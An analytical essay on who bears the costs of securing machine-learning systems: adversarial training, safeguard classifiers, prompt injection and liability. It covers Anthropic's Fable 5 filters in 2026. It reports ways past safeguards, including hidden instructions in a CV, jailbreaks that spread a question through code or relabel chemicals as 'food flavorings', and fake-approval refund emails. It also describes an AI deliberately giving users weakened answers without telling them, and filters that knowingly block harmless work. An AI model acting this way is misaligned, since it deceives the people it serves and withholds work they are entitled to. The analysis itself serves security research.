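# Who pays to secure machine-learning systems: costs, incentives, liability and disclosure

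## What securing a machine-learning system involves and why incentives matter

Machine-learning security means keeping a system trained on data working as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The system may be a spam filter, a camera that recognises road signs, or a large language model like those behind chatbots, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Defending such systems costs money, uses computing power and makes them somewhat less useful, and some attacks still succeed. Who pays depends on contracts, law and insurance as well as on engineering.

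When ordinary software has a flaw, someone can usually find the faulty lines of code and correct them. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes instead from its parameters, a huge set of numbers that are set by training and not chosen by hand. To remove an unwanted behaviour, the developer trains the model further, which also changes how it responds to other inputs. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attempts to talk Anthropic's Claude models past their safeguards succeeded less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, but more often against the next point release than against either.

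Web developers have fought a comparable flaw, SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. A careless website inserts whatever a visitor types into a form directly into a database command, so a visitor can type a command and the database will run it. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, and all of it influences the next word. Training can make the model favour the developer's instructions but can't guarantee that it will. Blocking known bad phrases does little, because an attacker can rephrase.

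### The main kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misjudges it. NIST, the US standards agency, illustrates the idea with stray road markings that steer a driverless car towards oncoming traffic. The attacker's search has a standard mathematical form, which Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, sets out as

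$$\min_{\delta:\,c(\delta)\le\epsilon}\; l\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y_T\big)$$

Here $x$ is the unaltered input, such as a photograph, $\delta$ is the alteration, $f$ is the model with its parameters $\theta$, and $y_T$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The function $l$ measures how far the model's answer is from $y_T$. The function $c$ measures the size of the alteration, which the attacker keeps below a limit $\epsilon$, often so that a person will not notice it.

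Adversarial training, the usual defence, runs this search during training. It repeatedly finds a bad alteration of each training example and adjusts the parameters to withstand it, which is one reason robust models take more computing to build. The resulting robustness holds only for the kind of alteration that $c$ describes, and Vorobeychik calls the common choices of $c$ highly stylised.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. A spammer who opens a few thousand mail accounts and marks his own messages "not spam" is trying to poison the filter. Attackers steal models and data by sending queries. A rival puts thousands of queries to a translation service and trains a low-cost copy on the answers, or a stranger gets a model to repeat a private address from its training data.

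The last two kinds mostly concern language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, as when a pupil who wants a forged doctor's note says it is a prop for a school play. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. Unlike a jailbreaker, the applicant never uses the model directly, and the recruiter does not know about the attack.

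*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, describes the known defences against each type of attack and the limits of those defences. None of them gives complete protection.

### A refund assistant and the people around it

Suppose an online kitchen-equipment retailer uses a language-model assistant to run its customer-service inbox. The assistant reads incoming email, looks up orders, replies, and can issue refunds without human approval. Such assistants are now fairly ordinary. *It’s a New Era for Agentic AI Risk* (Carter, 2026), a trade-press article, lists refunds and account changes among the jobs companies already hand to AI systems.

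The provider is the company that trained the model and rents out access to it. The deployer is the retailer, which built the model into its inbox and runs the resulting system. The users are the customers who write in. A third party is anyone the system can harm who has no contract with the provider or the retailer, such as a customer's sister whose home address is still in the order record from when she was sent a mixer as a present. The attacker is a separate party, most likely posing as a customer.

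An AI assistant might receive an email that asks for a refund and claims the head of customer service has already approved it. The email contains no hidden text or suspicious phrases, and the assistant can't tell from it whether the approval really happened. If the assistant ignores every such claim, it will turn away customers whose refunds were approved, but if it believes them all, it will pay thieves. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use a very similar case in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to argue that no fixed rule can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their argument is informal and depends on the assistant having no independent way to check. A reliable register of approvals would stop this trick, although an attacker could switch to a claim that no register covers.

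For their experiments, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which in only one version claimed that the assistant had prior authority to act. Two of Meta's filters for detecting injections scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The poor result was almost inevitable, because the filters saw only the email and not what the user had asked for.

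More worryingly, a model given extra training to resist prompt injection replied to 88.2% of the emails claiming authority, against 54.0% for the same model without the training. It had been told only to summarise the mail, so it should not have replied to any. In a separate test, an automated attacker that kept adjusting the circumstances it described succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant. Fixed attacks had beaten the same assistant in under 1% of attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, likewise concludes that prompt injection is "quite far from solved", even though defences now score almost perfectly on some standard tests.

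The retailer could limit what a successful attack achieves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, passes on the rule of thumb that danger rises sharply when one system can see private data, read material from strangers and communicate with the outside world. The refund assistant does all three. David C goes further, recommending that a model handling a stranger's text should have no more power than the stranger has. By that rule the assistant should not be able to issue refunds, since anybody can send an email. But the retailer will probably keep that feature and accept some of the risk, because refunds are a good part of why it bought the assistant.

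### Who guards and who suffers

Security economics starts from the observation that the people who decide how much of that risk to remove often don't bear the rest. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who did much to found the subject, writes in *Economics*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, that trouble is likely when the people who guard a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. His best-known example is the cash machine.

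*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) surveyed how criminals and dishonest staff stole from bank accounts through cash machines. In the United States, a court had believed a customer over the bank's experts when she denied making a withdrawal. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. Some customers took advantage of this rule, which cost the average American bank an estimated $15,000 a year.

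British banks faced no such rule. They denied that their systems were ever at fault and told people who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. One bank clerk issued himself an extra card on a Hastings woman's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. When she noticed and complained, the bank harassed her, and the theft came to light only because the clerk had an attack of conscience. The banks argued that a computer fault would scatter false withdrawals all over the country, so withdrawals near the customer's home must be due to the customer's own carelessness, but thefts by local branch staff also happen near the customer's home.

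*Why Information Security is Hard*, a later paper by Anderson, compares American banks with those in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The European banks became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks carried more liability, yet they suffered much less fraud and spent less on security. This puzzled Anderson for some years, because one would expect banks with more liability to spend more. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) credits the economist Hal Varian with suggesting that a law shielding the British banks had made them lazy. They still bought security, but had little reason to check that it worked.

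Anderson drew on court cases, victims' statements and interviews with former bank employees and criminals, and he was then advising customers who were suing the banks. Countries differ in more than their rules of proof, and a survey of failures cannot separate the effects of those other differences from the effect of the rules. The individual cases are detailed enough to make the mechanism believable, but they come from banking in the 1980s and early 1990s, and applying them to machine learning is an inference.

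Suppose an attacker persuades a retailer's refund assistant to send a customer's refund to the attacker's card, and the customer says she never requested it. If the retailer has to prove that she did, it has a reason to keep records of every message and to cap what the assistant can pay out. If she has to prove that she didn't request it, she needs records that only the retailer holds.

Something like the second arrangement may already exist for shopping agents, which buy things on a person's behalf. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking firm Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks view an authorised agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility. This is one executive's account, and his firm has a commercial interest in the subject. The article also names American Express as an exception.

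### Externality, moral hazard and the market for lemons

Economists have names for the ways in which the party that guards a system can differ from the party harmed when it fails. One is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision that caused it, like the smoke from a neighbour's coal fire. In Varian's computing example, a home user would willingly pay $100 for software to protect their own machine but hardly $1 to stop that machine from being used to attack Amazon. Econ Focus' *Cyberattacks and the Digital Dilemma* (2017) makes the same point with a case from October 2016, when attackers took over thousands of badly secured household devices and used them to disrupt Netflix, Twitter and other sites. With the refund assistant, the externality is the harm to the sister if an attacker gets the assistant to email out order records that include her address. She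 has no account the retailer could lose and no say in which safeguards it buys.

Moral hazard arises when someone is protected from the consequences of carelessness and others cannot see how careful they are. Anderson's textbook illustrates it with Volvo drivers, who have more accidents than others, perhaps because they feel safe and drive faster, or because bad drivers choose Volvos, which is a different problem called adverse selection. If the provider's contract leaves all refund losses with the retailer, the provider has less reason to spend another month testing the next version of the model against hostile emails, and the retailer cannot observe the testing. Concern for its reputation gives the provider a reason to test more, but only if customers can trace their losses back to the model.

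George Akerlof's "market for lemons" describes what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, buyers who cannot judge a product's security will not pay extra for it, and more secure products disappear from the market.

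Software that protects against prompt injection looks like a good candidate for this. A vendor can test its product on a fixed set of known attacks and publish an excellent score. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some of the defences that did best on fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, failed up to 50% of the time against attackers who could watch the results and revise their attempts. A second vendor that spent heavily on resisting such attackers might score about the same on the fixed test and charge more, so the retailer would have no obvious reason to choose it. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who can explain how theirs reduces the risk. This is sensible, but the retailer still has to judge the explanation. Tests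 of attack success can't show whether prices for these products have fallen as Akerlof's model predicts.

Anderson found that independent certification, the obvious remedy, also has incentive problems. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the vendor pays the evaluator and can shop around for the one who will ask the fewest questions. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government carried out the evaluations and then relied on the results itself.

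### Two separate bills

The retailer's system creates two kinds of cost, and much confusion comes from adding them together too early or counting only one. The first is the cost of defending, which includes the filter's fee, extra computing, staff to check the refunds it holds back, and week-long waits for honest customers it mistakes for thieves. These costs recur every month whether or not anyone attacks. The second is the loss when defence fails, which includes refunds paid to thieves, cleanup, and any harm to people whose data leaked. Different parties bear different parts of each. For example, the waiting customers bear some of the first, and the sister bears some of the second.

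Defence can also cost far more than the losses from attacks. In 2010 a network of hijacked computers called Rustock sent about a third of the world's spam. Anderson (2012) reports that its operators made about $3.5 million, while the world spent about $1 billion fighting spam. Rustock's one-third share of that spending is roughly $333 million, or about $95 for each dollar the gang took, which Anderson rounds to $100. The gang's takings are only a rough proxy for victims' losses, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Anderson concluded that society should spend more on arresting the few gangs responsible.

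For prompt injection, the second bill is hard to estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranked it the top risk for language-model applications in August 2026 for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded incidents. Attackers may have found easier targets, or victims may not have noticed the attacks or may have kept quiet. Even if attacks are rare today, they could become common later. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but by David C's account the attacks did not peak until around 2010, when a great many websites used databases and few of the owners had fixed the flaw.

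## What defences cost in computing, accuracy and functions

Some defence costs come once, when a developer trains a model or builds a filter, and others recur with every request. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) calls these initial and ongoing costs. It gives the extreme example of defences that classify each input many times with random variations, which multiplies the running cost by orders of magnitude. It also observes that every countermeasure against adversarial examples proposed by then made models less accurate on ordinary inputs. That loss of accuracy is also an ongoing cost, though not a computing cost.

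### Training on attacked inputs

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that developers still use. They looked for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The part in square brackets is the attacker's search, now for the alteration in a permitted set $S$ that makes the error $L$ on the correct answer $y$ largest. Training then makes that worst-case error small on average ($\mathbb{E}$) over all the examples.

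The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, cars and ships. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For every training picture, the program worked out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the model's error more, then moved the value by 2 in that direction. It did this seven times, staying within the limit, before the model learned from the altered picture.

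One network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, so its mistakes on 10,000 pictures rose from 480 to 1,270. Adversarial training also let it classify 45.8% correctly under the hardest attack tested, where an ordinary network gets almost none right.

The developer pays for the extra training once. Each attack step runs the network forwards and backwards again. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put a training step with the usual ten-step attack at nine times the computing of an ordinary one. Robust models also need more data. Their best network learned from 300 million synthetic pictures and took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. By the rule of thumb they use for language models (six operations per parameter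 per word fragment), training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion fragments takes about $4\times10^{22}$. Training a network to sort tiny pictures into ten classes therefore took at least a fortieth of the computing needed to train a small language model.

Withstanding attacks takes a bigger network than classifying clean pictures does, which also raises the cost of each use. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave the same answer to every picture.

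Robust training now takes somewhat less computation. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best robustness with 20% less training computation. Training against faster attacks has also improved. Mądry and colleagues had found that a network trained against a one-step attack had no resistance to stronger ones. But *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a fast method called AAER classifies 22.9% of images correctly under attack on CIFAR-100, a difficult set with a hundred classes, against 23.8% for ten-step training. Both scores are low, but the fast method is less than a percentage point behind.

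Accuracy has recovered mostly in the most robust models, which tend to be very large and to train on huge amounts of extra data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists a most robust CIFAR-10 model that scores 93.6% on clean pictures and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks, both far higher than in 2017. Smaller models have improved less. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 86.36% on clean pictures and 52.70% under a 20-step attack for a 2026 method, using a network and an attack similar to those Mądry and colleagues used. In nine years, resistance at this size has risen by about seven points and clean accuracy has not risen. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports raising both scores together, but compared with earlier adversarial training, not with an undefended model.

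Buyers need that second comparison, but robustness papers seldom print it. Bunzel looked up the ordinary accuracy of the same network designs for 186 robust models. Where an exact match existed, the robust models trailed by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. For models defended against a weaker kind of attack, the gap on CIFAR-10 was 4.0 points. Bunzel's headline average for CIFAR-100 is higher, at 17.5 points, because it includes approximate matches. It is probably wrong, because the calculation for the top model subtracts 75.13% from 95.34%, which is the comparison network's score on the much easier CIFAR-10.

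The newest model in this survey dates from 2024. The ordinary scores come from published papers that used different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models had extra training data, which improves their results. With equal data, the loss of accuracy from making a model robust is therefore likely to be somewhat higher than these averages.

More computing will not eliminate the errors that attacks cause. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Even then, they expect accuracy to level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer match their labels in people's eyes either.

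### Who loses the accuracy

When accuracy falls by eight points on average, it can fall much more for some kinds of input. For *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another adversarially, then counted the mistakes in each class.

| Class | Error on clean pictures, ordinary training | Error on clean pictures, adversarial training | Error on attacked pictures, adversarial training |
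|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The defence reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 points for cars. It also protected the cat class the least. The training data had equal numbers of images in each class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the difference.

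Xu and colleagues use a simplified problem to explain why defending a classifier can make its errors more uneven across classes. In one such problem, the classifier sees a single number for each picture. Cars average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and cats average +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off that minimises total mistakes is −0.34, which gets 4.8% of cars and 12.1% of cats wrong. If an attacker can shift any number by 1 towards the other class, the developer has to plan as if cars averaged −1 and cats +1, and the best cut-off moves to +0.24. On clean pictures, the classifier now gets 1.3% of cars and 18.9% of cats wrong. The attack brings the two classes closer together, and the classifier then makes the fewest total mistakes by protecting the compact class and misclassifying more of the spread-out one.

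This explanation is incomplete, because the easy class improves in the simplified problem, while in the real experiment cars got worse too. But it shows that minimising total error can cause an unequal loss even with no bias in the data.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports the same pattern across datasets, network designs and training schedules, and attributes part of it to classes that resemble each other. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) computed a guaranteed minimum level of robustness for each class in 17 CIFAR-10 models. The cat class scored lowest in 76% of the models, and models that were more robust overall tended to have wider gaps between classes.

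Developers can avoid part of the gap between classes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes a 2023 method that tailors the training attack to each class, improving results for the worst class while maintaining the average. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* tried giving weak classes more weight in training, but overall accuracy or robustness fell. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that giving an under-represented group more weight in training can also leave that group easier to attack.

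Xu and colleagues worry that face recognition could protect some ethnic groups better than others. Their experiments used images of objects and house numbers, so the same effect in face recognition is plausible but untested there. If it does occur, a company could buy a more secure face-recognition system whose loss of accuracy falls mostly on the customers who were already recognised worst, and the average accuracy on the data sheet would not reveal this.

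### Filters around the model

Developers can define attacks in advance for pixel values but not for language, so providers of language models also use safeguard classifiers. These are smaller automated systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block any that look dangerous.

The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, which sells the model being guarded and supplied nearly all the figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers trained on examples that a language model generated from plain-English rules about permitted and forbidden chemistry. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pair cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

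Sharma and colleagues estimated from price lists that the two classifiers add 23.7% to the computing. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average exchange had 19,323 tokens (word fragments) of input and 607 of output, all of which the classifiers between them have to read. The team priced this reading at Anthropic's published rate for the smaller model behind the classifiers, then divided by the published price of the guarded model's own work. The result is a ratio of prices, and it matches the ratio of computing only if Anthropic's profit margins on the two models are similar.

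*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had learned to get past the old pair of classifiers by scattering a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code, or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings". The first version of the new system used a single classifier that read the question and answer together. It caught more of these attacks but used 50% more computing than the old pair.

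The saving came from checking in two stages. Let the expensive check cost 1 per exchange, let a cheap first check cost $c$, and let the cheap check pass on a fraction $f$ of exchanges for a closer look. The average cost per exchange is

$$c + f\cdot 1$$

In a first attempt, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on everything. The final version replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe, a small formula that reads numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate small classifier. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and added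 almost no compute of its own, so the total fell to roughly 0.055, an eighth of the first attempt.

A first check that uses little computing can also be more prone to false alarms, because these lead to a second check rather than a refusal. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the new system's computing overhead at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The paper puts it at 3.5% of the old system's overhead. If the old system added 23.7% to the model's own computing, that is about 0.8%, which roughly agrees with the announcement. The same checks would make up a larger share of the bill on a cheaper model.

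The refusal rates need more care, because each comes from a different measurement. Converted to a common scale, they look like this:

| System | Refusal rate | Refusals per ten million | What Anthropic measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | about 44% | 4,400,000 | all refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
| 2025 version, all mass-casualty weapons | about 1.74% | 174,000 | false positives on Claude.ai traffic |
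| 2025 version, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 38,000 | rise in refusals over the unguarded model, 5,000 conversations |
| Older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 7,300 | share of live traffic refused |
| 2026 version | 0.05% | 5,000 | share of live traffic flagged in one month |

The announcement reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But 0.38% of 5,000 conversations is only about 19, so with sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.55%. The two rates also use different units, since the first is a share of conversations and the second a share of single queries. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design in their own comparison, it refused 0.073%, and the new version's rate is about a third lower than that. The announcement calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on "harmless queries", but the paper counts everything the system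 flagged, which would include real attempts to get weapons advice. The test was also a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores real traffic but its scores are not used to block anything.

The saving in computing is large, and none of this reduces it much. The refusal rate was already low by the end of 2025, in large part because of better-chosen thresholds.

The range of forbidden topics matters at least as much as the filter's design. With the same 2025 method, a filter covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused more than four times as much traffic as one covering only chemical weapons. A provider that wants to filter every kind of misuse should expect to refuse more than 0.05% of traffic.

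Refusals also affect some topics more than others, and Sharma and colleagues found the increase more noticeable on chemistry questions. If, for example, chemistry made up 1% of ten million requests but half of 5,000 refusals, 2.5% of chemistry requests would be refused, about a hundred times the rate for other requests.

Filters also require one-off spending and labour for testing. Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers $95,000, and Cunningham and colleagues recorded about 1,700 hours of attempts to get past the final version of their system. A provider has to repeat such testing whenever it changes the system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also screens in two stages, starting with a fast filter that checks only whether the conversation touches on biology.

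### Longer reasoning before the answer

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an OpenAI study, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes the company's own o1 models harder to attack. In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker wrote that text and tried to make the model answer 42 or the right answer plus one. In many of these tests, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The models had no training against these attacks, and longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so in this case, unusually, greater robustness does not reduce accuracy.

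Having a model reason before it replies, as a defence, adds computing to every request. Suppose a retailer's refund assistant reads 2,000 tokens of email and order history at $3 per million and writes a 300-token reply at $15 per million, for a total of about 1.1 cents. If the model first writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning at the same price as the reply, the email costs 5.6 cents, and a month of 100,000 emails goes from $1,050 to $5,550. These prices are illustrative, but the proportions are typical of short replies, and a filter that adds 1% to computing costs is very cheap by comparison. The reasoning also improves the answers, so not all of the increase is a security cost.

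Whether paying for more reasoning helps depends on the attack. When the rule is clear, more reasoning helps the model apply it. When a request is ambiguous, an attacker can look for wording that doesn't plainly break the rule, and Zaremba and colleagues found cases where extra reasoning made no difference. The email about an already approved refund is probably such a case, since reasoning can't supply the missing fact.

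Wu and Xiang (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1, more robust to attacks. But if attackers can see the reasoning, longer reasoning makes the model easier to attack. A provider that wants the added robustness must therefore hide the reasoning, which prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer.

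Longer reasoning also does not replace adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra computing at answer time adds more robustness to models that are already robust. A developer who skipped the one-off cost of adversarial training may therefore get much less robustness for each dollar spent on reasoning.

### Restricting what the agent can do

All the defences described so far try to improve the judgement of a model or a filter. Another approach is to assume that a hostile email will sometimes fool the model, and to design the system to limit the harm. CaMeL, a 2025 design, does this for agents, which are models that take actions with software tools.

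In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this software as labelling each piece of data by its source and checking every tool call against a policy that uses those labels.

Say an employee of the retailer asks the agent to send a supplier the delivery schedule the supplier requested. The program finds the supplier's latest email, has the second model extract the name of the document, fetches that document and sends it to the address on file. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list to someone else, the instruction has no effect, because the steps were fixed before the email was opened. If the program had taken the address from the email itself, the address would be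 labelled as coming from an outsider and the policy could block the message. The attacker can still influence the document name, so the policy also has to limit which documents may go to outsiders.

The defence takes at least one extra model call for each task, plus the software that does the checking. The loss of functions is probably a bigger drawback. An agent that fixes its steps in advance can't do a job whose steps depend on what the text contains, such as "read the supplier's email and deal with whatever they need". A refund assistant is especially hard to defend because its entire job is to act on strangers' emails. The retailer could allow refunds only to the card that paid, for orders delivered in the past thirty days, up to $100. That would stop most theft, but the assistant would also turn away a customer whose card has expired or whose $400 mixer arrived broken, and staff would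 have to deal with them.

The retailer will probably have to write these policies and keep them up to date, because only the retailer knows its own refund rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also recommends replacing CaMeL's original Python-like language with one built for security to strengthen the guarantees, which would take substantial engineering work. Unlike a filter, though, a policy of this kind does not become less effective when attackers find new wording.

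### How running costs reach customers

A provider that uses more computing on each request can raise its price, tighten its usage limits, answer more slowly or accept a smaller profit. Anthropic says the 23.7% extra computing for its first Constitutional Classifiers made its models "more expensive to use".

If the provider passed on the full overhead, a business that pays by the token would see a monthly bill of $10,000 rise to $12,370 with the 2025 classifiers, or to about $10,100 with the 2026 version. Subscribers who pay a flat fee would be more likely to notice a lower usage limit. With a fixed stock of chips, a 23.7% overhead means the provider can serve only 81% as many requests (1/1.237), so an allowance of 100 messages would have to shrink to about 81. With a 1% overhead, it would shrink to 99.

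Delay is harder to price. A filter that reads a whole answer before releasing it would make every user wait, so Sharma and colleagues built theirs to score the text as the model writes it. This approach doesn't work for reasoning, which has to come before the answer. At 100 tokens per second, 3,000 tokens of reasoning take half a minute. That hardly matters for the retailer's email inbox, but it would be a serious problem for a telephone assistant.

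Price rises and tighter limits affect every customer, including the great majority who never ask about chemistry or receive a hostile email, while each refusal affects one person. The provider's accounts record the computing in full, but a customer who leaves after a refusal appears there only as slightly lower use.

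## What safeguards ask of users

Safeguards burden users in two ways that hardly show in a provider's accounts. They block some harmless work, and many AI agents stop and ask the user to decide whether an action is safe. Both burdens became easier to see in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually broad filters, and published data on how people behave when the company's programming agent asks them for permission.

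### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, which only selected organisations could use. The company believed the model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to help criminals do serious damage. Fable 5 therefore came with safeguard classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

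That is a much higher rate than the 0.05% of queries flagged by the company's weapons filters, Constitutional Classifiers. Part of the difference is that a session can contain many queries, but the Fable filters also cover far more ordinary work. The switches were spread unevenly across users. At the average rate, a programmer who opens ten sessions a day would see one about every two days. But Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, so a biology teacher would have got Opus 4.8 nearly every time, and a novelist might never have seen the notice.

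Many of these false positives were intentional. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent. It also weakens jailbreaks, because many get a request only slightly past the filter, and with a wide margin, requests just past the filter are probably harmless.

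A little algebra shows why a filter might reasonably block requests that are almost certainly innocent. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $H$ the damage to other people if the model answers it, and $B$ the cost to a harmless user of a wrong block. Blocking does less damage than answering when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If a wrong block costs the user $2 of lost time and a harmful answer costs outsiders $20,000 (both figures are invented), the threshold for blocking is about 1 harmful request in 10,000. A filter should therefore block a type of request if 1 in 5,000 is harmful, because the 4,999 harmless users lose about $10,000 in total while outsiders avoid a loss of $20,000. Sending the request to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it justifies a wider margin, because the user loses only the difference between two answers, which lowers $B$,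 the cost of a wrong block.

$H$ should include only the damage that an attacker could not have done with some other tool, which matters for what happened in July. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. $H$ was therefore close to zero for this behaviour.

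Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, accepting that it would flag more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. The US government had meanwhile responded to the Amazon report with an export-control order that took the model off the market for nearly three weeks. A wider margin may also stop more dangerous tricks that nobody has found yet. But I'd guess that the July change did more to settle a dispute with the government than to protect outsiders, while interrupting programmers' work.

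Anthropic had also limited help with building frontier AI models, at first secretly. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users who asked for such help could get a deliberately weakened answer without being told. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling", and within a day or so Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

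In its apology, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. Its explanation, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, is that people can probe a safeguard they can see. An attacker who gets a notice knows to rephrase, so a visible filter has to be broader to withstand repeated attempts. The logic is sound, but a secret filter leaves harmless users unaware that an answer is bad, and they may build on it. For that reason, most people would probably prefer the extra notices.

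### From June to November

Anthropic narrowed the filters three times after July.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Switches in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More false positives in coding and debugging, with no figure |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology switches |
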